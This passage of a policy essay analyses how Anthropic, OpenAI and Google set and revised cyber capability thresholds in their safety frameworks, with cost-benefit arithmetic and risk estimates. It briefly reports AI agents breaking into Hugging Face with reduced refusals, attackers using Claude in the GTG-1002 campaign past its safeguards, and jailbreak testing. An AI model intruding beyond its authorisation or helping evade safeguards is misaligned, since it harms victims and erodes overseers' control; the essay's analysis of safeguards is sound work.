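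In 2023 Anthropic had instead allowed for lowering a model's safety level later if defences against cyberattack improved. With that approach, the safeguards start early and the company removes them once the evidence shows they are unnecessary, whereas with the 2024 approach they start only once the company decides they are needed. The results differ only while the evidence is mixed, because the 2023 approach keeps the safeguards in place during that time and the 2024 approach does not.

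### What Anthropic knew by the end of 2025

The right level for a cyber threshold was still unclear at the end of 2025. One sign of this is that Google had rewritten its cyber levels twice that year. But Anthropic had made little visible progress on the question. In March 2025, it added a second threshold for weapons and split its threshold for AI research in two, but the cyber passage in the version of its policy published in May was word for word the same as in October 2024.

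In the March version, Anthropic also promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stricter safeguards, according to its change log. It activated the stricter ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, but the list did not change again until February 2026.

There was good evidence for the second premise. Google's Big Sleep agent and the systems in DARPA's competition had found flaws in real software, and some of those systems had fixed them too. But the argument holds only if defenders gain about as much as attackers, and the espionage campaign GTG-1002 gave some reason to doubt that. The organisations it targeted could have used AI models for their own defence, but some of the attacks still succeeded.

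The second premise is also a weak reason for having no threshold. When a skill is useful to both attackers and defenders, a company can give vetted users access to it and withhold it from everyone else. Anthropic said in 2024 that it would consider tiered access of this kind. A cyber threshold could have required it, which would have let defenders keep using a model that reached the threshold.

The third premise supports waiting, which makes sense if the evidence arrives before models gain the ability. Anthropic learned from biology that it may not. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such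 studies finished. Cyber tests are faster than laboratory work, but finding out whether defenders keep up with attackers across the whole economy, as the third premise requires, could take years.

### What the assessments led to

Anthropic promised to test its models' cyber abilities and hoped to publish updates about every six months. In early 2025, it reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the Cybench CTF challenges within five attempts, up from about 5% for its best model a year earlier. It had also written its own challenges to check that its models' improvement did not come from solutions in their training data.

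This was a more than sixfold rise in a year, but Anthropic had no threshold to compare it with. Solving a third of the challenges might have been close to a dangerous level or far below it, and the policy required no cyber safeguards in either case. OpenAI also found its CTF scores hard to interpret, but it had to decide each time whether the model was below the High threshold.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows what a cyber threshold could have added. In the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the company acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached this threshold, which was the ability to do the work of a junior researcher. At the launch of Opus 4.5, Anthropic therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The threshold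 had thus led to a new duty before any model reached it. Because Anthropic had set no cyber threshold, growing doubt about its models' hacking abilities could not have the same effect.

GTG-1002 could have been such an occasion. One example in the "Cyber Operations" entry is running large intrusions that are hard to detect, and the attackers had used Claude at nearly every stage of several intrusions. The match is imperfect because the entry is about destructive attacks and this group was spying. But if the entry had been a threshold, Anthropic would have had to show that its models were safely below it, which would have been hard after GTG-1002.

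Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards in 2025 because of chemical and biological weapons rather than cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need these safeguards and that Claude Opus 4 was the first model released with them. The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers that block dangerous content. Anthropic describes the standard behind them as primarily about chemical and biological risks.

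The other half of ASL-3, protection against theft, did help with cyber, because criminals who can't steal a model can't use it for hacking. But in May 2025 Anthropic decided that this protection need not stop sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. Its reasons concerned only weapons and AI research. It thought, for example, that large numbers of people were more likely to get weapons knowledge from an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft. This reasoning doesn't apply to cyber, because a state's hackers would need only one stolen copy of a model that could write zero-day exploits.

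### How cyber left the policy

| Versions | Thresholds | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research | On a list for investigation |
| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | Two for the same weapons; two for AI research | The same |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | Two for chemical and biological weapons; one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; one for automated research | No entry |

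Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and left out the "Cyber Operations" entry. It had promised to determine a cyber threshold in a later version, but the new version does not set one or repeat the promise. Neither the change log nor the announcement explains the omission.

The new text does suggest two possible reasons. One is that Anthropic wanted to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. It now describes these as the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A cyberattack could easily meet the 2023 definition of a catastrophe but not this one. The new text also dropped the thresholds for radiological and nuclear weapons.

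The other possible reason is that Anthropic had started to deal with cyber in another document. On 19 December 2025, it published its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with a Californian law that took effect the following month (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). Anthropic says the framework has a tiered system for evaluating models against each risk it covers, including "cyber offense". The company calls its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy its view of best practice, which may go beyond what the law requires, but on cyber the policy now requires less than the framework does.

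Version 3.4 could still cover cyber indirectly. Its threshold for automated research refers to fields where fast progress could threaten international security, and it gives the example of weapons development, which might include cyberweapons. For now, though, Anthropic evaluates only research on AI itself. Once a model reaches that threshold, the policy recommends a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a powerful state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would cover cyberattacks. But the threshold requires a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff, or a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and a model could have extremely dangerous hacking abilities long before that.

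Anthropic's later documents reflect the same priorities. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists five changes to the policy since the previous report, including revised thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. None of the changes concerns cyber. In October the company finished an automated system that searches for ways around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), its goal for this system concerned the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons.

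### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. Axios reported that the company was holding the model back because of the risk of hacking, which fits the warning by Carlini and colleagues about careless releases. The policy in force that month had no entry for cyber, so this is a fairly clear case of a company acting on cyber risk without a threshold in its main safety policy. (The compliance framework may have influenced the decision, since it had covered cyber since December.)

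Nothing in the policy prevented this. On 2 April, Anthropic had clarified that it remained free to pause development or take similar measures even where the policy did not require them. Anthropic's discretion also led to a stricter outcome here than OpenAI's threshold did, since OpenAI put Astra on general release with its advanced cyber abilities restricted.

In Project Glasswing, the partners worked with Anthropic to find and fix flaws in important software. Between April and July they found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). This is strong evidence for the second premise of 2024, that defenders can use the same abilities. But these defenders had a head start because Anthropic kept the model from everyone else. Their success therefore supports restricting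 access, which a threshold could have required.

Restricting access also has a drawback. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal commentary, argues that the limited release probably benefited mainly organisations that already had excellent security. Others, such as small hospitals with old software, needed the help more.

By October, Anthropic had widened access considerably. It merged Glasswing into a three-tier programme and tested the safeguards for two of the tiers on Claude Opus 5.5. The tests used ten multi-stage attack scenarios, with five attempts at each.

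| Access | Who can get it | What it allows | Result of 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Anyone | Reviewing code, fixing known flaws, finding flaws in one's own source code | All 50 blocked at the first prompt |
| Defense | Security teams, smaller security firms, some individual researchers | Also analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities | 46 blocked at some point, 4 succeeded |
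| Red Team | Companies' and governments' own testers, security testing firms | Also simulated attacks on systems they are authorised to test | None blocked, 34 succeeded |
| Specialized | A few organisations, reviewed with the US government | Also tests of power grids, bank transfers and other high-risk systems | No figure given |

The results show that the safeguards treat the tiers very differently, but they do not measure how well the safeguards would resist someone determined to get round them. They also weaken any claim that the lack of a cyber threshold meant Anthropic was ignoring cyber risk, because by this point it had a more finely graded system for controlling access to hacking capabilities than any of the three companies had described in 2023 or 2024.

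The company also became less confident that defenders could keep up. In November 2026 it announced that it would soon give software makers 30 days, down from 90, to fix serious flaws that its models report before it makes the flaws public. It had based its earlier deadlines on the assumptions that fixes could move at human speed and that others were unlikely to find the same flaw, and it now thinks both are wrong, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. In 2024 the company had hoped that defensive use might make stricter safeguards unnecessary, but if a second model will soon find the same flaw, defenders benefit only if they install the fix first.

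### Discretion and accountability

When a company decides case by case, outsiders have no rule they can use to show that it decided badly. Anthropic's employees can anonymously report possible violations of its policy, and about once a year an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures. But releasing Mythos Preview to everyone in April would not have broken any cyber rule, so there would have been no violation to report. The decision was cautious because the people in charge were cautious at the time, and they could decide differently about the next model, especially if a rival had already released something similar.

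Thresholds can also make a company prepare earlier. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, because it needed them to meet the ASL-3 standard for chemical and biological weapons. The policy created no comparable pressure to build safeguards against hacking. In September 2025, four months after the weapons classifiers were in place, GTG-1002 got past the hacking safeguards Anthropic had. A cyber threshold might have led the company to build better ones sooner, but nobody can know whether that would have stopped the group.

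The main reply is that a misplaced threshold can mislead people. If a company announces that its model is below the threshold, customers and governments may conclude that the model is safe, even if it could already help a gang attack thousands of small businesses. A written threshold doesn't guarantee accountability either. Future of Life Institute (2025) found no clear link between OpenAI's written levels and particular tests, so outsiders had to trust OpenAI's judgement too.

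A cyber threshold can also go out of date unusually fast. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic illustrates its draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a widely used piece of software. A model that found this flaw before the public knew about it would have given attackers an enormous advantage, but finding it today gives them none because ordinary scanners can find it too.

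This is a good reason to define cyber thresholds in terms of new flaws, or to update them often, but a weaker reason to have none. Anthropic published seven new versions of its policy between March 2025 and July 2026, so it could have corrected a bad threshold within months. The draft scale also has a problem, because it compares a jailbreak with what existing models can already do. Each time a rival releases a dangerous model, less of what Anthropic's models can do counts as severe. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic avoids this by comparing its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

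Anthropic's experience with biology is the strongest evidence against the reply about misleading thresholds. Anthropic found its biology thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, and often could not tell whether a model had passed one. When in doubt, it applied the safeguards anyway, so even an ambiguous threshold led to protection.

A company can also be held to account without a fixed threshold if it has to publish its argument that a model is safe, because outsiders can then dispute any step. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how to make such an argument for cyberattacks. The developer starts with the claim that its model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks this into smaller claims about particular threats. It then supports each smaller claim with the model's results on tasks that stand in for the threat.

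Anthropic's 2026 policy already relies on arguments of this kind. For the simpler chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic could have recommended the same for cyber without choosing a level of hacking ability. The template is designed for models that lack dangerous abilities, and Anthropic could hardly claim that Mythos Preview lacks them, so its argument would have had to rest on its safeguards, including how often determined testers get past them.

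## Were the thresholds too high or too low?

Anthropic thought AI might help defenders so much that stricter cyber safeguards would be unnecessary. Whether a threshold is in the right place depends on whether the safeguards are worthwhile. That depends on how likely severe harm is without them, how large it would be, how much of it they prevent and what drawbacks they have.

### Comparing the cost of safeguards with the risk

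Let p be the chance that a model causes severe harm if its developer releases it without safeguards, and L the resulting loss. Let r be the share of that risk the safeguards remove, and C their cost, including the value of the defensive work they block. The safeguards reduce the expected loss by prL, so they are worthwhile when p is greater than C / (rL).

In an invented example, L is $200 billion, r is 0.5 and C is $500 million. Then rL is $100 billion, and the safeguards are worth their cost when p exceeds 0.5%. A developer could be 99% sure that a model will not cause a catastrophe and still have good reason to restrict it. The table shows how the break-even value of p changes with r and C when L stays at $200 billion.

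| Share of the risk removed (r) | C = $100 million | C = $500 million | C = $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 25% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 2.8% |

Nobody knows p precisely, but a developer that wants the best result on average can use its average estimate. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that p is 0.1% and a 10% chance that p is 5%. The average is 0.59%, so the safeguards in the example are worth using, even though the developer thinks the model is probably too harmless to need them.

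Uncertainty about r can reverse that answer. Safeguards may stop most amateurs but few professional teams, and p may be high only if professionals can use the model well. Suppose the safeguards remove 90% of the risk if p is 0.1%, but only 10% if p is 5%. They would then prevent about $260 million of damage on average, less than their $500 million cost.

When the harm comes from many small attacks, the extra damage per year replaces pL. With the same r and C, the safeguards are worth their cost once a model adds $1 billion of damage a year. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* compares 27 estimates and puts the worldwide total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised the central figure by 0.2% would therefore justify the safeguards.

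### Published estimates of the risk

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. For each kind, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a success causes. They then estimated how these numbers change when attackers have a model that can solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. Murray and several co-authors worked at SaferAI, a research organisation.

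The model multiplies these numbers, so small increases compound. If AI raises each of the four by 20%, expected damage roughly doubles (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). Murray and colleagues found that no single number drove the increase across their scenarios. A threshold based on one striking ability could therefore remain uncrossed despite a large rise in risk.

With the best models of late 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies, partly because of how Murray and colleagues produced their estimates. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. For the others, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five fictional experts, and one human checked the results for implausible values. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the humans expected far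 larger increases in damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

They also argue that a developer can't know how much its safeguards reduce the risk if it measures only a model's abilities. Such a developer doesn't know r in the cost rule.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines in more depth the danger from worms that destroy or lock data. A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Halstead and Righetti, who both worked at GovAI before Righetti joined OpenAI, estimate that the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. Both worms relied on exploits that had leaked from the US National Security Agency earlier that year. Halstead and Righetti conclude that a shortage of such exploits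 is the main obstacle to more attacks of this kind.

A survey of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) described a freely downloadable AI model that lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers build such an exploit in three months of full-time work.

| Median estimate for 2026 | If AI stopped improving | With the imagined model |
|---|---|---|
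| Experts: chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage | About 12% | 41% |
| Superforecasters: the same | About 5% | 15% |
| Experts: expected damage from all such worms | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Superforecasters: the same | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti also built a model that combines attackers' ability, their willingness and the damage from the first major worm. Its estimate of the increase was smaller, at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a forum post about the SaferAI work, guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than asking them about each step. The worm survey gives some reason to doubt this. When respondents answered directly, they estimated damage of $10 billion to $15 billion a year without further AI progress, but major worms have caused only about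 $1 billion a year since 2009. Halstead and Righetti find the higher figures implausible.

Even the smaller estimates could justify expensive safeguards. The superforecasters estimated an increase of ten percentage points, which adds at least $1 billion of expected damage, so safeguards that prevented half of it would be worth at least $500 million. But each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents. The scenario also assumed that anyone could download the model, which is more dangerous than a company running it on its own servers.

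### The case that the thresholds were too high

Attackers were using AI in real intrusions before any company treated a model as dangerous enough to need strict cyber safeguards. In September 2025, when GTG-1002 was using Claude in its campaign, OpenAI and Google judged their best models to be below their thresholds. Safeguards take months to build. If a company starts building them only when a model reaches the threshold, attackers may already have had months of help from weaker models, and they will get more help before the safeguards are ready.

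The first premise is weaker than it seems, because GTG-1002 used a model from Anthropic, which had no cyber threshold. The campaign suggests what models of that generation could do for a capable group, but it does not show that OpenAI or Google set their thresholds at the wrong level. The premise about lead time is well supported, since OpenAI needed months to build its safeguards against misuse, and its internal monitoring wasn't ready when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

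The main reply is that the damage was far below the harm the frameworks address. GTG-1002 got into a handful of organisations. If five victims had each lost a hypothetical $20 million, the total would be $100 million, or 0.05% of $200 billion. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that it handles many lesser harms by other means.

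The reply is correct about past damage, but that is a poor guide to risk when rare events cause most of the harm. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch, which stopped it after seven hours. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of the 2017 worms could have cost about $100 billion.

The frameworks also define severe harm so strictly that hardly any cyberattack would qualify. Lloyd's, the insurance market, modelled three extreme worm attacks and estimated losses of $85 billion to $193 billion. Even the worst of these falls slightly short of "hundreds of billions", so it would count only if it also killed or gravely injured thousands of people. If a company ignores all smaller losses, p will be close to zero for almost any model, and nearly every threshold will look cautious. The cost rule counts losses of any size. For a loss of $10 billion, the safeguards in the example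 are worth their cost when p exceeds 10%.

Small attacks could also add up to a large loss without anyone being able to prove it. GovAI calculates that a 20% rise in cybercrime would add about $100 billion a year in losses, enough to reach the level that some companies treat as severe. Its estimate of total losses leaves out stolen intellectual property, and therefore much of the damage from espionage. GovAI doesn't think the available data could directly reveal a gradual increase caused by AI, because many victims never report crimes and definitions keep changing. It suggests looking for indirect signs, such as AI-written code in malware and criminals' discussions of AI tools.

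### The case that they were too low

In February 2026, OpenAI began widely releasing models that it treated as High. In September, it put Astra on general release two days after finding that the model had reached Critical. No known catastrophe followed. One argument is that if such models can be widely used without disaster, the thresholds were too low and burdened defenders for little benefit.

That burden could be large. In two weeks of work with Mozilla, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox, 14 of them of high severity. Those 14 equalled about a fifth of the high-severity flaws fixed in Firefox over the previous year, according to Halstead and Righetti. Denying Mozilla the model would have left some of those flaws unfixed for longer. Safeguards can also block honest work by mistake, as the false alarms in OpenAI's February tests suggest.

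Monitoring a model during training also costs money. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports an overhead of 20%. At that rate, a training run that cost $1 billion, again an invented figure, would need another $200 million. If monitoring halved the risk of a $200 billion loss, it would be worth the cost as long as the risk without it was above 0.2%.

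The released models had safeguards, so the absence of a catastrophe doesn't show that the safeguards were unnecessary. The Hugging Face intrusion provides some evidence of what similar models can do with fewer safeguards. OpenAI found that it involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both running with reduced cyber refusals.

Even a dangerous model without safeguards would probably go nine months without causing a catastrophe. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 5%, ten times the break-even point in the example, the probability of getting through nine months without one would still be 96%. If the yearly chance were 0.5%, it would be 99.6%. These probabilities are so close that the nine months without a catastrophe in 2026 are almost no evidence about which yearly chance is right.

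The harm restrictions do to defenders is a better argument, but it applies more to how long the restrictions last and whom they cover than to where a threshold sits. Halstead and Righetti expect the release of a model that is better at finding and exploiting flaws to increase the risk of worms for two weeks to three months. AI helps people write both exploits and patches faster, but it does less to get the patches installed. In one test, Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit for a Windows flaw within 31 minutes of the patch's release. Halstead and Righetti think defenders would plausibly start to benefit after six to twelve months, as software that its makers have checked with AI replaces older versions.

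This supports giving defenders early access before a wider release. The median respondents in the worm survey thought a four-month head start would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release, though several respondents doubted that four months was long enough to fix so many flaws.

Restrictions also become less useful once attackers can use another model. Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate that freely downloadable models are about six months behind the best ones, and advise developers to count only the harm of the first six to twelve months when they set thresholds. If the risk is spread evenly over a year and an unrestricted equivalent appears halfway through, safeguards on the original model can remove at most half of the risk. Those safeguards could remove much more if most of the risk comes in the first three months.

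### OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI attached no restrictions to Medium, which covered models that only made skilled attackers faster. That level would have been too low a trigger for the restrictions OpenAI later applied at High, but a reasonable one for cheaper measures such as extra account monitoring. If the monitoring cost $20 million a year and prevented a tenth of the added harm, it would pay for itself once faster attackers did $200 million of extra damage a year, or 0.04% of GovAI's estimate for all cybercrime. OpenAI removed Medium in April 2025, five months before GTG-1002 used a model in just the way the level described.

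OpenAI's 2023 threshold for High was too high because it required the model to work without human intervention. In the worm scenario, hackers work with the model for three months, and the expected damage still rises by billions of dollars. A model could give them that help and still be rated Medium. The criterion about building exploits also left almost no time to prepare, because a model that meets it may already be able to supply the scarcest part of a worm.

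In 2026 OpenAI applied its High threshold at a more suitable point. It started in February, when its models' ability to attack hardened products was still in doubt. Two months later, Anthropic described exploits for browsers and operating systems. None of the exploits Anthropic demonstrated met all of Halstead and Righetti's criteria for a major worm. The FreeBSD attack, for example, was powerful enough, but too few machines run that system. Halstead and Righetti still found it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos would give hackers the help described in their survey.

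OpenAI's safeguards therefore started shortly before the risk of a single severe attack probably rose, as a threshold is meant to ensure. They started in time only because OpenAI acted before it was sure. The High threshold was still too high for cheap attacks on small organisations, since OpenAI had designed its misuse safeguards mainly for larger campaigns.

OpenAI's 2023 wording of its Critical threshold covered all software projects, which was far too high. The later wording covers "many" critical systems and is still demanding, since NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage with exploits for one operating system. The high threshold is less of a problem if the safeguards at High work, because OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* reserves Critical for "unprecedented new pathways" to severe harm.

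However, Critical was too high a threshold to trigger the strictest controls on OpenAI's own experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had assessed at High, took part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The unreleased model that also took part may have contributed more, but the incident is good evidence that strict controls on testing should begin before Critical.

### Google's two levels

Whether Google set its cyber autonomy level too low depends on whether small attacks are counted together. If each is judged alone, the level was too low, because one automated attack on a small business does far too little damage to matter in a framework about catastrophes. But a 1% rise in cybercrime would cost about $5 billion a year. If safeguards cost $500 million, for example, and prevented half of that rise, they would save $2.5 billion, five times their cost.

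The worry about small victims has some support. In Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenarios, AI greatly increased successful attacks on small companies but only modestly increased those on large ones. *Who Pays?*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, also suggests that small and foreign companies may suffer the heaviest losses because security resources are so unequal.

Google's autonomy level was therefore set close to the right point for the total harm from small attacks. The 2024 version required full automation, which was slightly too strict, since a gang saves almost as much if a person spends two minutes on each attack. Google relaxed that requirement in 2025 but removed the level altogether later that year.

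Google's 2024 threshold for helping human attackers was too high. A model reached it only if it could enable an amateur to carry out a severe attack, but the hackers in the worm scenario already have moderate skill.

The tenfold cut in cost that Google required in 2025 was better suited to worms. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the kind of exploit a worm needs sells for about $10 million. If a quarter of hackers could build one in three months, getting one would take four hackers on average, or a year of work in total. Even at the $500,000 salary that Google's researchers assumed, the exploit would cost a twentieth of its market price. If the rest of the attack cost $1 million, which is only a guess, the total would fall from $11 million to $1.5 million, or about sevenfold. The model would fall just short of Google's threshold but add billions of dollars of expected damage. For attacks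 whose costs are spread over several stages, the threshold was much too high.

The current wording depends on expected harm "at severe scale". It could in principle match the cost rule closely, but it gives no figure for that scale, so we can't tell whether it sets a higher or lower threshold than the others.

### The distance between levels

A well-placed threshold helps little if models reach the next one before the safeguards for that level are ready. OpenAI went from treating a model as High to finding one at Critical in about seven months, whereas four Google models in a row crossed the alert threshold without reaching the CCL. Mowshowitz had pointed out in 2023 that OpenAI's two levels were close together. A model could reach High in either of two ways, and he thought a model that could do both would be almost at Critical.

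How far a threshold should sit below the dangerous level of capability depends on how fast models improve and how long the next safeguards take to build. Suppose models become dangerous when they can complete cyber tasks of a certain length, and the safeguards take six months to build. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, a company must start building them when models reach about 41% of the dangerous length (2^(−6/4.7)). If it doubles every eight months, as the institute had estimated earlier, the company can wait until about 59%. A company that set its threshold at 59% would have about three and a half months to build the safeguards, instead of six, if task length actually doubled every 4.7 months.

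Models therefore reach fixed levels in quicker succession when progress speeds up. Task length grows almost threefold in seven months at the newer rate, compared with about a year at the older one.

A company can start building safeguards when it forecasts that a model will reach the next level within the time they take to build, rather than relying on a fixed distance. OpenAI did much the same when it began planning for High in December 2025. Starting early costs money, but safeguards don't block any defensive work until the company turns them on, so it makes sense to build them at a much lower level of risk than would justify restricting a model.

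## Were the thresholds too vague to guide decisions?

A company can start building safeguards in time only if it can tell how close its models are to a threshold. It can't tell reliably if two competent assessors could disagree, given the same evidence, about whether a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI's levels are the best place to look for such disagreement, because the company reworded them and used them to judge a series of models.

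### Three descriptions of High

OpenAI described its High level for cyber in December 2023, April 2025 and December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the April rewrite gave "clearer operational guidance".

| | December 2023 | April 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | "Hardened" | "Reasonably hardened", for whole operations only | "Well-defended" for exploits; companies or industrial sites for intrusions |
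| Exploit | Proof of concept of a high-value exploit | Discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws | Working remote zero-day exploit |
| Human role | May supply the strategy for an operation, nothing more | None mentioned; the model automates the work | May run the intrusion, if the model "meaningfully" assists |
| Other ways to qualify | None | Anything else that removes a bottleneck to scaling up attacks | None mentioned |

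The April changes mostly made High easier to reach. "Reasonably hardened" is a lower standard than "hardened", though OpenAI did not say how much lower. An ordinary company network with all its updates installed could count as hardened, reasonably hardened or neither. The exploit condition no longer mentioned hardened targets, so a flaw in common office software might be enough if attackers could use it. OpenAI also introduced its two conditions with "including", which left room for others. However, the April text no longer mentioned a person supplying the strategy, which may have made High harder to reach.

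The December description was harder to meet for exploits, which now had to be finished and work remotely. It was easier to meet for intrusions, because a model could now reach High by helping a human intruder, whereas the earlier texts had required it to work alone.

The attacks that Anthropic's Mythos Preview used to take over Linux worked only for someone who could already run programs on the machine. Judged on that ability alone, the model would probably have reached High under the first two descriptions. It would not have met the December condition for exploits, because the attacks were not remote.

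An assessor might also not have known which description of High to use. OpenAI published the December description in an announcement without replacing its framework, and in February 2026 it went back to the April wording. Between those dates, it kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model was not consistent enough. That is a sensible reason if a model must automate attacks to reach High, but a weak one if it only has to assist, since a skilled intruder can correct its mistakes. The decision therefore fits the April wording much better than the December wording.

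### From all software to many critical systems

In April 2025 OpenAI also changed the first condition for Critical from producing zero-day exploits for "all software projects" to producing them for "many hardened real-world critical systems". Any model that met the old condition would presumably meet the new one too, since all software includes hardened critical systems. The level therefore became easier to reach, though it was still extremely high according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

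But "many" is vaguer than "all", because one assessor might accept three systems and another might require thirty. OpenAI's explanation of the level doesn't clarify the number, because it still refers to exploits for "all software". The second condition, devising and carrying out new attack strategies from a general goal, stayed the same.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI placed at Critical in September 2026, probably would not have met the first condition of 2023. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters* reports that OpenAI's vice president Amelia Glaese said Astra could write exploits for multiple well-protected systems without human guidance at every stage. "Multiple" is far short of "all", and her description allows for some human guidance.

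Astra also scored 42.4% on the ExploitGym benchmark, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. It might have scored higher with more time, but it is hard to argue that a model with that score can exploit all software.

Astra could still have reached the 2023 level through the second condition, for which OpenAI published much less evidence. If Astra met neither condition, it would have been at High, where the 2023 rules allowed development to continue. The change from "all" to "many" may therefore have determined whether OpenAI's rule about halting development applied to Astra.

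Both versions also require exploits "of all severity levels". This phrase complicated a debate in July 2026 over whether OpenAI had reached the Critical threshold, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the more capable of the two models involved appeared to have met the threshold, as Nolan reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed that this was the plain reading, but added that the phrase might require a more severe exploit, such as one that takes control of the core of an operating system.

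OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were at Critical. Two weeks later, it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, at High. OpenAI had much more evidence than its critics, so their disagreement doesn't by itself prove that the wording was vague. Johnston's doubt proves the wording was vague because it was about what the phrase meant, which more evidence about the intrusion could not have settled.

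### Two borderline systems

Two hypothetical systems show where the companies' wordings lead to different verdicts. The first finds 1,000 genuine flaws a month in ordinary business software, at $10 each, but can't write exploits. The second steals data from a medium-sized company without further human help once a person has named the target. The company installs updates promptly, and its staff watch for alarms during office hours.

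| Wording | Cheap flaw finder | Intruder given a target |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2023) | Not met | Met if the network is hardened; otherwise depends on which tasks an operation must include |
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Arguable, if finding flaws was the bottleneck | Met if the network is "reasonably hardened" |
| OpenAI, High (December 2025) | Arguable, as help with an intrusion | Met if the intrusion is complex and stealthy |
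| OpenAI, Critical (2023 and 2025) | Not met | Arguable, if the network is hardened and the strategy is new |
| Google, autonomy (2024) | Not met | Doubtful, because a person chose the target and it has some defences |
| Google, enablement (2024) | Not met | Met if the person is an amateur and the attack is severe |
| Google, uplift (September 2025) | Depends on the expected harm | Depends on the expected harm |
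| Anthropic, ASL-3 (2023) | Probably not met | Depends on how much it raises the risk of catastrophe |
| Anthropic, "Cyber Operations" (2024) | No threshold | No threshold |

OpenAI's oldest wording, from 2023, gives the clearest answer for the flaw finder. It explicitly discounted weaker abilities to find flaws, so two assessors would both rate the system below High. That answer may still be a bad one, since finding flaws in bulk can help attackers even if each flaw is ordinary. The later wordings let an assessor take this into account, but they don't specify how many flaws would be enough to meet the threshold.

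The intruder is a much worse case, because two assessors with the same evidence could defensibly give the system very different ratings under the 2023 text. One who thinks the network isn't hardened could leave it at Medium, which carried no restriction on release. The other could decide that the network is hardened, that the system's strategy is new, and that naming a company amounts to giving the system "only a high level desired goal". That would put it at Critical, where OpenAI would have had to stop developing it unless safeguards lowered its score.

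Under Google's 2024 wordings, by contrast, the system might reach the enablement level when an amateur names the target but not when an expert does, even though it does exactly the same work in both cases.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI's critics accepted that its High level applied to GPT-5.3-Codex but disputed what that level required. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards its framework required, and might therefore have broken Californian law (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 2026).

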